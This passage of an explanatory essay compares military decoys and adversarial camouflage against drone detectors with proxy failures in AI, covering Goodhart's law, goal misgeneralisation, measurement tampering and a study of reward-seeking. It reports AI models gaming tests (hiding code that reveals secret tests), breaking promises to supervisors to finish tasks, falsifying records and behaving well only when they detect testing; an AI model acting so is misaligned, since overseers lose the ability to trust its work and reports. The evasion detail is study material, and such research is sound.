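A pattern beside a vehicle leaves the vehicle unchanged, and a driver can park next to it. The pattern can work if the detector uses the surroundings as evidence, as the radar networks did with grass. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues looked at maps of which parts of an image influenced overhead detectors and found that the area around a target mattered. They then computed patterns for that area and report that these worked against several detectors without covering the target. *CBA* (2023), from the same team, criticises earlier methods for needing to cover the target.

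In Du's digital tests, the strips around the car cut scores by 81% and the roof pattern by 71%. With real cars, the roof pattern did better. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, got similar results in new digital tests, with cuts of 86% for the strips and 73% for the roof pattern. They suggest that a roof pattern stays in place relative to the car, while a small error in laying out the strips, or a change of viewpoint, alters how they line up with it.

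This paper's table of physical results contains Du's numbers and cites Du's paper, and the total numbers of video frames also match, so the paper isn't a second physical test. Later authors have nonetheless counted it as independent evidence.

Woo and Lee's digital results also show how much a pattern's apparent success depends on the measure. The computed roof pattern cut average precision from 56% to 6%, a loss of 50 points, but a random pattern cut it to 20%, a loss of 36 points. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed design. That fits their results for the detector's score, where a random pattern had only 40% of the computed one's effect, but it doesn't fit their results for average precision.

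### Measured colours and a same-sized control

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared every computed pattern, 2 metres square, with an ordinary decal of the same size. They ran most of their tests in a simulated city, with views from straight above to 70° off vertical. They computed the patterns on seven vehicles and tested them on 2,534 views of three others, a box truck and two pickups.

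They also tested how accurately their printer reproduced colours by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing the result with the colours they had requested. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. They then computed two patterns with identical settings except for the available colours. One could use an evenly spaced set of digital colours, as is common in such work, and the other could use only colours the printer had produced.

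They tested both patterns under 13 conditions. Six used segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as vehicle, road and so on. Three used a segmentation model that looks for whatever a text prompt describes, with a different prompt each time. The other four used detectors, which draw boxes around objects. With one of the prompts, the model found no vehicles even without a pattern, so that condition produced no result.

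The measure of success is

net effect = A − K

where A is the share of vehicles that the model misses with the computed pattern, and K is the share it misses with the ordinary decal. Both count only vehicles that the model finds when they carry nothing. The abstract calls the control decal "optimized", but the description of the method makes clear that it was not. The table shows the results for the four detectors.

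| Detector | Missed with ordinary decal (K) | Missed with digital-colour pattern | Missed with printable-colour pattern | Larger net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.1 points |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 1.9 points |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.6 points |

In this run, the net effect was no more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector. The team repeated the computation twice for each set of colours, and in one repeat the effect on Faster R-CNN reached about 2.9 points, which is still tiny.

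Much of the raw effect came from simply placing an object on the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues report that the control accounted for between half and nine tenths of the misses. Their table supports this range for three of the detectors, but the share for Faster R-CNN is only about a third.

The segmentation models were more vulnerable. The largest net effect was 0.596, on DeepLabv3, but that model found only 27% of the vehicles in the first place. Net effects on the other five ordinary segmentation models ranged from 0.013 to 0.181.

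Limiting the pattern to printable colours didn't consistently weaken it. Over three runs, the printable pattern was clearly stronger against three of the six ordinary segmentation models and clearly weaker against the text-prompted model and two of the detectors. The team suspected that duller colours or a smaller palette might help, but neither explanation held up when they computed 11 more patterns to check. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar brightness and vividness gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, so the particular hues evidently matter, though the reason is unknown.

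### One pattern for every view

Averaging over conditions makes a pattern usable but removes most of its effect. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, with no restriction on colour. Each pattern made the segmentation model miss its vehicle and, on average, erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area the pattern covered. A single unrestricted pattern computed for all the training images erased only 6.5% of those pixels, and the printable one erased 3%.

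Patterns that have to work everywhere mostly suppress detection of whatever lies under them, much as an ordinary cover does. When a picture shows a vehicle vanishing from a model's output, someone may have computed the pattern for that picture alone.

Height also made a large difference. Against one segmentation model, with the camera almost directly overhead, the printable pattern succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres.

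### Twenty-one photographs of model cars

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the pattern and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small model photographed up close fills as much of the picture as a full-sized vehicle far away. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the pattern and one without, and 21 of the pairs corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs with the pattern.

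This doesn't prove that the pattern never works. If its true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The simulated rate the team uses for comparison is 0.121, just below the bound. At that rate, 21 trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time, so the test can't rule out the simulated rate.

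The test is probably even less informative than this suggests. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position aren't fully independent. If each position counts as one trial, the bound rises to about 0.35. The 0.121 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, which put all four detectors at 0.11 or less at every viewing angle. If the true rate were 0.05, close to RetinaNet's overall rate in simulation, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about a third of the time.

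The one physical success came from a pair that the team excluded because it corresponded to a height below the simulated range. The success fits the finding in simulation that patterns work better from close up, but it is a single photograph. The team estimates that a proper test would need about a hundred pairs.

Shrestha and colleagues say their result is consistent with two independent studies, one by Hartnett and one by Woo and Lee. Only Hartnett's was a separate physical test. But Du's printed patterns did lower the scores of real cars, so the physical evidence is more mixed than that comparison suggests.

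### Stronger claims from 2026

Several other papers from 2026 report much larger effects, mostly for patterns that cover more of the target.

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to repaint whole vehicles in real photographs, some taken from directly above. The team, which included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, made the vehicles resemble their surroundings while lowering the detector's score. Average precision fell by more than 38%. The paint in these photographs was digital, and the team calls the method's transfer to the physical world "promising".

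Lou and colleagues built detailed digital reconstructions of vehicles and computed patterns to cover their whole surface. They report that the patterns lowered average precision by about 6 points more than the best earlier method, in both digital and physical tests. They studied detection by self-driving cars, which view other vehicles from the road rather than from above.

The most impressive drone result is for hiding people. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a computed pattern on a real shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer with a drone. In digital tests, Faster R-CNN missed 93% of people wearing the pattern. This depended on the specific pattern, since an older computed pattern repeated over the same clothes led to only 3% misses. When the team didn't vary the person's apparent size while computing the pattern, the success rate fell to 59%. The team reports that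 the printed clothes also worked in the drone footage. But they computed the pattern for cameras between 2° and 18° above the horizontal, a much lower angle than in the overhead tests on vehicles.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tests clothing too, but on computer-generated people. The program adjusts the positions of 256 points, each of which colours the area nearest to it from a fixed camouflage palette. The result looks like ordinary military splinter camouflage. With the best palette, average precision was 0.70 for random arrangements of the colours and 0.26 for the computed one. The random arrangements are a good control, and the difference shows that arrangement can matter a great deal when the pattern covers all of someone's clothes. Recolouring the finished pattern with another palette removed most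 of the effect, so fading or inaccurate dye could be a problem. The researchers make no claim about physical use.

These results are consistent with the small effects Shrestha's team measured for a decal on a roof. They suggest that a computed pattern works better when it covers most of the target, but no one has yet run a comparable test on full-sized military vehicles seen from above.

### What the attacker knows about the model

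Nearly all of these patterns come from researchers who had complete access to at least one model, known as white-box access. Du and colleagues defend assuming such access because an attacker may know that the detector comes from open-source software, or may obtain a copy and reverse-engineer it. They add that the assumption lets the defender see the worst case.

An army normally keeps its recognition model secret, so, as Adhikari and colleagues note, the side hiding its equipment doesn't know in advance which detector the other side uses. Even if both sides start with the same open-source model, retraining on secret images changes the weights. Capturing a drone might help, just as a downed Su-25 gave the Americans Soviet flares to test. But it would help only if engineers can extract the model and the enemy hasn't replaced it since.

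Without a copy of the detector, the attacker has to compute the pattern on other models and hope that it transfers, which it sometimes does. Yan's pattern for Faster R-CNN also caused a miss rate of 96% on a closely related model, but only 40% on YOLOv3. A version computed on YOLOv8 caused a miss rate of 67% on that model and 14% on YOLOv9. The Fraunhofer pattern, computed on one version of YOLOv10, lowered average precision by between 0.18 and 0.51 on other YOLO models.

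Shrestha's team tested how well patterns transferred between two segmentation models that differed only in the part that extracts features, using the ordinary decal as the baseline. On the first model, a pattern computed on that same model had a net effect of 0.152, and one computed on the second model had a net effect of 0.060. Access to the model gave no such advantage with detectors. The team computed its main patterns with full access to RetinaNet, but their largest net effect was on YOLOv8n, which the team had not used to compute them.

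Researchers can also see the model's score after each of thousands of changes to the pattern, whereas a truck crew learns only whether a drone attacked. An army can install a new model on its drones with a software update, while its enemy would have to print new patterns and fit them to every vehicle.

All this makes simple camouflage hard to beat. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a computed pattern is a serious threat only if it works at least about as well as cheap, familiar methods, but they didn't compare the two. A crew that doesn't know the enemy's model may well be better off with a net, which can hide a vehicle from many models and from people.

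## What a successful deception shows about a learned objective

A flare, a computed pattern and a false satellite signal can all misdirect a machine, but they are not equally good evidence of what it was tracking. The strength of the evidence depends on where the gap was between what the designers wanted and what the system used.

| Where the gap lay | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A physical proxy | Torpedoes and towed noisemakers, missiles and flares, radar and foam drones with lenses | A worthless object had the proxy feature |
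| A correlate in the training data | Radar networks that used the ground, the robot trained on walking Marines | Conditions changed and the correlation broke |
| A pattern specific to one model | Computed patterns on cars, aircraft and clothing | Someone searched for an input that this model got wrong |
| A false measurement | Spoofed satellite navigation | The receiver computed a wrong position and everything after it worked normally |
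| A false success measure | Truck counts in Laos, tank counts in Kosovo | Reports included hits that had destroyed nothing of value |

Some cases fit two rows, such as the AIM-9P, which relied on physical proxies that its engineers had tuned to American flares. The striped trucks would belong with the training correlates if the stripes work, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

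In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. They describe a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and so accepts every state in which M is at least some threshold c. A detector with an alarm threshold works the same way.

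The regressional variant needs no enemy. If M = G + noise, then choosing cases with a high M also selects for noise. When G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected goal for a case that scores M is

M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

If the goal value and the error in the score have equal variances, a case that scores 2 has an expected goal value of 1. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether this is an instance of Goodhart's law, since it is just the error that any imperfect measure has.

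In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy into a region where its relationship to the goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone intervenes and breaks that relationship. The simplest version is metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes students' grades without the students learning any more. In the adversarial variant, an agent with different aims causes the relationship to break down.

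| Where the gap lay | Nearest variant | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A physical proxy | Adversarial, by metric manipulation | Well: the enemy raises M and leaves G alone |
| A correlate in the training data | Extremal | Loosely: the ground or the posture was unfamiliar, but no score had to be extreme |
| A pattern specific to one model | Adversarial, by making the regressional error worse | Fairly well: the attacker selects for the model's error |
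| A false measurement | Adversarial, by metric manipulation | Loosely: a spoofed phone shows the wrong place even if nobody steers by it |
| A false success measure | Adversarial for the dummies in Kosovo | Poorly for Laos, where the Americans' own rule caused much of the error |

The label "adversarial" appears so often because Manheim and Garrabrant define that variant by who breaks the link between proxy and goal, and the other three by how the link breaks. They say that other agents can act through any of those three mechanisms.

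A larger mismatch is that their definition requires optimisation to cause the collapse. This is true of Foxer, because nobody would have towed noisy pipes behind a ship if torpedoes hadn't homed on noise. But a radar network that misclassifies a vehicle on new ground does so whether or not anyone acts on the label.

Russia's bounties for destroyed Western equipment fit the pattern known as the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Both schemes paid for evidence of success, which people could produce without achieving the intended result.

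### How a decoy separates the proxy from the target

Goodhart's law describes how a proxy stops working. To find out which proxy a system uses, someone has to observe it when the proxy and the target come apart. This rarely happens in training or ordinary testing, so the system's behaviour fits both. For a heat-seeking missile, the possibilities are:

| What is in view | If the missile tracks aircraft | If it tracks small hot objects |
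|---|---|---|
| A jet | Follows | Follows |
| Empty sky | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| A flare | Ignores it | Follows |
| A jet with its exhaust hidden | Follows | Does nothing |

The two rules lead to different behaviour only when there is a flare or the exhaust is hidden. Suppose an engineer thinks both rules are equally likely, and that a missile would follow a flare 90% of the time under the heat rule and 5% of the time, by mistake, under the aircraft rule. Seeing one missile follow a flare multiplies the odds of the heat rule by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, raising its probability from 50% to about 95%. A thousand hits on jets without flares would leave it at 50%, provided missiles hit jets equally often under both rules.

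A successful decoy shows that its features were enough to trigger the system. It doesn't show which of them mattered, a problem that also arose with the Soviet flares. It also doesn't show that the system needs those features. On MSTAR, for example, a network could score well using either the ground or the vehicle alone. Successful camouflage is better evidence that a system needs a feature, but only if the camouflage removes that feature and changes little else.

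A successful deception shows something about a learned objective only if the system also had enough information to do better. A spoofed drone flies to the wrong place under any steering rule that relies on its receiver, so the error shows little about the rule. An air defence crew's shot at an unarmed Gerbera doesn't reveal a mistaken rule either, because the crew can't tell which Gerberas carry warheads.

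### Decoys fool people too

The Russian drone crews who reported wooden HIMARS launchers wanted to destroy real launchers and used the outline as evidence. Their mistake doesn't show that they were trying to destroy wood. Perhaps a machine that falls for a decoy also has real targets as its objective and uses appearance as evidence.

The objection is correct that a single deception shows only what evidence a system relied on. But the crew and a simple seeker respond differently to better evidence. If the next frame of video shows planks and nails, the crew can call off the strike, whereas a T5 torpedo circling a noisemaker could not use such evidence.

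A better test is to expose the decoy and see whether the behaviour changes. This test can also apply to people. A crew that wanted to destroy launchers and a crew that only wanted the bounty would behave identically until they recognised the dummy. The first crew would then stop, while the second might fire anyway.

### Is it the wrong goal or a wrong perception?

A soldier who shoots at a mannequin has a reasonable goal and a false belief. The same may be true of a machine that targets a decoy, in which case the deception reveals a fault in the machine's perception but nothing about its objective.

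*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly distinguishes two kinds of failure in new conditions: capability misgeneralisation, in which a system acts incompetently, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it acts competently towards a goal its designers didn't intend. The difference matters because a better model of the world should reduce failures caused by planning with a faulty one, but it helps a system that ranks outcomes wrongly to reach the wrong outcome.

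By this standard, most of the military failures look like faults in perception. A sharper camera, for example, would help a crew tell a wooden decoy from a real target. Missile seekers are harder to classify. A more sensitive heat detector would make the problem worse for an early Sidewinder, because it would pick up flares from further away, while a second infrared band would reduce the problem. "Steer towards heat" describes both how such a missile perceives an aircraft and what it pursues, so it has no separate goal to compare with its perception.

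A classifier doesn't pursue anything. It turns an image into a label and takes no steps to bring about one label or another. This limits what "learned objective" can mean for most of the systems in these cases. For a recognition network, the term can only refer to the features that determine its output. A successful deception can be strong evidence about those features without being evidence that the network has an aim.

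### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have argued over a similar case since the 1980s. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, so it will snap at a pellet flicked past it as readily as at a fly. They disagree about what the brain state that triggers the snap represents. The pellet has fooled the frog if that state means "fly" or "food", but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog saw correctly and was just unlucky.

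The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the main answers, which try to derive meaning from biological function, roughly what evolution selected a trait for. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal, which here is the frog's prey-catching system. That system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she says the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander starts instead from the system that produces the signal. She argues that evolution can't have selected the frog's eye for responding to nutrition, because the eye can't detect it, so the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing".

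Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's snapping is aimed at flies or at small dark moving things. If the two always occurred together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but evolution selected them for pumping, because thumping did nothing for survival. This reply doesn't fully solve the frog's case, because detecting a small dark thing and swallowing something nutritious both helped to cause the frog's success.

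Fred Dretske's example is even closer to a battlefield decoy. Some marine bacteria can't survive in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's field and guide them down to mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske saw that the magnets misled the bacteria if they are supposed to indicate where the safe mud is, but worked perfectly if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

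The choice also determines whether the bar magnet is a decoy or a form of spoofing. If the bacterium's sensor measures the local field, its reading is correct and the magnet is a decoy. If the sensor measures the Earth's field, the magnet has falsified the reading, which is spoofing.

Dretske's first solution was to require learning. A creature that can keep finding new ways to detect the same thing doesn't depend on a fixed list of cues, so it is best described as detecting the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list of cues is complete. A trained network's list is complete once training stops.

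Paul Pietroski's invented creatures, the kimu, suggest that one more experiment would not settle the matter. Kimu enjoy the sight of red, which leads them to climb a hill each morning. Evolution favours the trait only because the climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk straight to it. Pietroski takes this as evidence that they see and want red. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, they represent "fewer snorf this way". Nobody disputes what the kimu would do, so a decoy can't resolve the disagreement.

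*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* notes that philosophers are reluctant to say that such states have no definite meaning. Engineers can more easily do without an answer. A weapon's designers decided what it was for, so chasing a flare is an error by their standard, whatever the seeker's signal means. Predicting behavior doesn't require an answer either, since a frog that snaps at one pellet will probably snap at the next, whatever its internal state means.

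### Blind spots or real features

When a flare decoys a missile, the missile is fairly clearly responding to heat, which flares and engines both give off. A computed pattern often resembles nothing recognizable, so the cause is harder to identify. The pattern may contain features that the network learned because they predict the label, or it may exploit a blind spot unrelated to the training images.

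Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real features explain much of the effect. They studied changes to photographs that are too faint for people to notice, not printed sheets. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images x. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

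E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint texture averages +0.02 in pictures of cats and −0.02 in pictures of dogs. The texture predicts the label well, but shifting it by 0.03 in the opposite direction reverses the prediction. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it predict the label, whether or not the feature is robust to such changes.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs of ten kinds of object and altered each one slightly until a network gave it a different label, such as "cat" for a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered images, using these wrong labels as the correct ones. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the faint changes must have contained something that helps to identify real cats.

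Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the changes might also contain faint traces of the robust features that people use. Goh found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new labels were chosen at random. In another version, Ilyas and colleagues moved every class to the next label in a fixed order. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then mislabel every dog, so leaked traces can't explain correct answers.

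In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated that version with two methods of altering the images. The standard method is designed only to fool one network. Nakkiran's is also designed to keep ten other networks correct, which should remove any features that networks share. The table shows results for a limit on the change to each pixel and a limit on the total change. Guessing would give 10% in the last two columns.

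| Method and limit | Fools the original network | Also fools a new network | Trained on the altered images: correct label | Trained on the altered images: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, total change | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total change | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

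Nakkiran's alterations fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled another, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful from the changes. The alterations therefore seem to exploit accidental properties of one network's weights.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features: telling nearly black images from nearly white ones. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, a network trained until it had memorised the errors could be fooled by tiny changes, but it was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

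Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, not that all do. Because some do, they argued, removing bugs from networks won't be enough. They added that in their experiments, networks learned more from the faint changes than from the visible shapes. Nakkiran's results agree when the limit is on total change, but not when it is on the change to each pixel, where the shifted label was ahead, 40.4% to 23.7%.

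Each explanation is evidently right about some examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs". Researchers still dispute how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the view that the network is not at fault if it uses a pattern people overlook: "if the test suite didn't imply the behavior we wanted, that's our problem". It also notes evidence for another explanation, the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

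This suggests testing military patterns on networks that their makers didn't use. A pattern that also fools those networks may exploit a feature that many networks learn. One that loses most of its effect on a newer version of the same model, as the YOLO clothing pattern did, probably exploits something specific to the older version. The test needs an ordinary sheet of the same size as a control, because a plain sheet's effect would carry over to other networks too.

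### Goal misgeneralisation

Classifiers don't act, so the clearest evidence about learned goals comes from systems that do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes instead of giving it correct answers. In CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the team moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

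Like a decoy, the moved coin separated two goals that had always coincided. It also left the same ambiguity, because the agent might have learned either to move right or to approach the wall behind the coin, and the team needed further experiments to favour "move right". Even that description is a little too simple, since the coin still had some influence: agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible. The part of the network that predicted future reward had also learned a different proxy from the part that chose actions, so there may be no single objective to find.

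Two other games gave similar results:

- An agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it often collected every key before it opened the remaining chests, which gained it nothing.

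A misclassification is a wrong output for one input. Goal misgeneralisation requires a whole course of action that is capable and yet earns little reward. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One treats it as an agent that optimises some reward, and the other as a device that follows a fixed rule. They speak of goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average,

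p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device)

A T5 torpedo would probably fail this test. The rule "turn the rudder towards the louder side" describes the device briefly and completely, so adding that the torpedo seeks noisy things explains nothing more.

Langosco and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate capability from goals in classifiers, and the distinction isn't completely clear in games either. They suggest that an agent might not recognise the coin in a new place, which would make its failure partly perceptual.

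Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a smaller share may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose the coin is away from its usual place in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right loses at most 10 points in each of those levels, or at most 0.1 points on average across all levels, so training that stops within 0.1 points of the best possible average could produce it. Selecting agents by their largest loss in any level would exclude this one, because it loses 10 points in some levels.

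### Tampering with the measurement

The truck counts in Laos went wrong because the score depended on evidence that could look right even when the truck was still usable. AI researchers study a version of this problem in which the system being scored causes the false evidence. In a well-known example from Paul Christiano's group at the Alignment Research Center, an AI guards a diamond, and its trainers judge it by what a camera shows. Training would reward the AI for keeping the diamond safe, but also for making the camera show a diamond that is no longer there.

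Researchers call this measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, provides test cases for detection methods and calls for more and better test cases. It also suggests training systems to act in such settings and measuring success more directly.

Exploiting a flawed score differs from tampering because nobody interferes with the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative. A network that predicts human ratings may then learn to favour length, and a system trained against it will write longer answers that are no better. The paper left out active manipulation because the models of the time weren't powerful enough for it, but warned that this could change.

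When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests.

The dummies in Kosovo closely resemble tampering in one respect, since both produce a good score without the intended result. But the Serbs could only affect what the pilots saw. They couldn't alter the pilots' reports or hide a dummy from an investigator who later stood next to it. An AI with broad access to its own test environment might be able to change every measurement its trainers use.

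### Grader or user?

When the automated grader that scores a model's work in training rewards helpful work, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to help. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) found a way to tell the two aims apart.

The team trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that presented the grader's and the users' differing preferences as ordinary facts. The documents never described how AI models behave, so a model had no behaviour to copy from them. Stating the difference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because capable models may not believe it or may recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a test and wrote what the user wanted.

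The documents always covered two parties with opposite preferences. In earlier trials they had covered only one, and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. One copy of a model read that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, and another copy read the reverse. If R₁ is the share of programs with double quotation marks from the first copy and R₂ the share from the second, the measure is

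gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Switching the preferences cancels any general liking for one style.

They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. They used three matters of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required 36 separately trained copies for each stage. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the grader's advantage over every other party grew from the early stage to the late one, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. That comparison is an important control, because if the model had simply become better at absorbing documents, the gaps should have grown for all pairs.

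The team followed the quotation-mark test with a more serious one. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A gap of 4.2 means that switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, compared with about 2 at the early stage. The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest, but it became much more honest when it learned from them that the grader rewarded honesty. Results were similar on a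 second task that tempted models to falsify records.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested it on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of these models, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points without that training to 86 with it. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15.

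This is much stronger evidence about a learned objective than a missile chasing a flare. The model had information about both parties, so its choice wasn't a failure to tell them apart. The researchers also changed what it had learned about the parties' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Caution is still warranted because the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. A model that shows no gap may also not have recalled the documents.

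### Where the military comparison stops

The main lesson from flares for AI models is to test two explanations by finding a case in which they predict different behaviour. How often flares diverted seekers is no guide to how often trained models will learn the wrong goal.

Military decoys such as flares also need an enemy who looks for a gap between what a weapon detects and what it is meant to hit, and builds something to exploit it. The people who write a flawed grader usually want the model to succeed, but training can still lead the model to exploit the flaw without anyone intending it, because any behaviour that scores well becomes more likely.

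A missile that chases a flare is usually just wasted. Langosco and colleagues worry more about capable agents with the wrong goal, because they can use their abilities to cause very bad outcomes. Better planning would make such an agent more dangerous, whereas learning to recognise flares would make an aircraft-seeking missile work better.

A missile also behaves the same whether or not engineers are testing it, so anyone with a Soviet flare could expose the AIM-9P's fault. A language model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

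Even with the method of Højmark and colleagues, researchers can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Both kinds of model would follow the grader as long as the grader could affect them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to convince a model that no grader was watching or could respond to its behavior.

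## How to specify a target class that is hard to fake

An engineer who learns which proxy feature a weapon relies on can look for a better one. An enemy can fake almost any measurement at some price, so a good specification makes a convincing decoy cost nearly as much as a real target. The specification must also still accept real targets, a requirement that most of the remedies have trouble meeting.

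### What a launcher has to do

A launcher's outline is cheap to copy in plywood, but a working launcher also has to move, communicate and eventually fire. A rule that required detecting at least one of these behaviors before an attack would exclude most wooden copies, and repainting the copies wouldn't defeat it.

The drawback is that launchers do these things only occasionally. Suppose a launcher moves at random times, on average once every six hours. A drone that watches it for t hours sees it move with probability

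1 − e^(−t/6)

which is 15% after one hour and 86% after twelve. Few drones can stay over enemy territory that long. Firing is the hardest of the three to fake, but an attacker who waits for it has let the launcher do what the attack was supposed to prevent.

An enemy can also hide what real equipment does and make dummies appear to do it. With Ukraine's Patriots, a rule that required radar emissions would miss most of the real ones and accept a cheap transmitter. A rule based on movement would accept the dummies that soldiers move around.

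Small functional details may be more useful. The Modern War Institute article opens with a Russian strike on what analysts took for a Patriot radar. Bloggers who later studied the video noticed the wrong type of generator, missiles that looked wooden and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck towards the wreck. The generator was a good clue because a radar needs a suitable power supply. But Ukrainian crews already build dummies partly from broken equipment, and they could remove that clue by using a broken generator of the right type. A generator running hot under load would be harder to fake than one that doesn't run.

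### Two sensors and one heater

A second sensor gives the decoy builder another feature to match. If a decoy fools a camera 30% of the time and a thermal sensor 30% of the time, and the two errors are independent, it fools both

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

or 9% of the time. But if one heated replica imitates both signatures, the decoys that fool the camera are mostly the same ones that fool the thermal sensor, and the joint rate can stay near 30%. When each sensor has error rate p and the errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

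p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, this gives 9% for ρ = 0, about 20% for ρ = 0.5 and 30% for ρ = 1. The number of sensors therefore matters less than whether one simple deception can fool them all.

How much the second sensor helps depends on what it costs to imitate both signatures. Suppose a plain decoy costs $10,000.

| Decoy and sensors | Cost of each decoy | Chance of success | Cost per success |
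|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoy, camera only | $10,000 | 30% | $33,000 |
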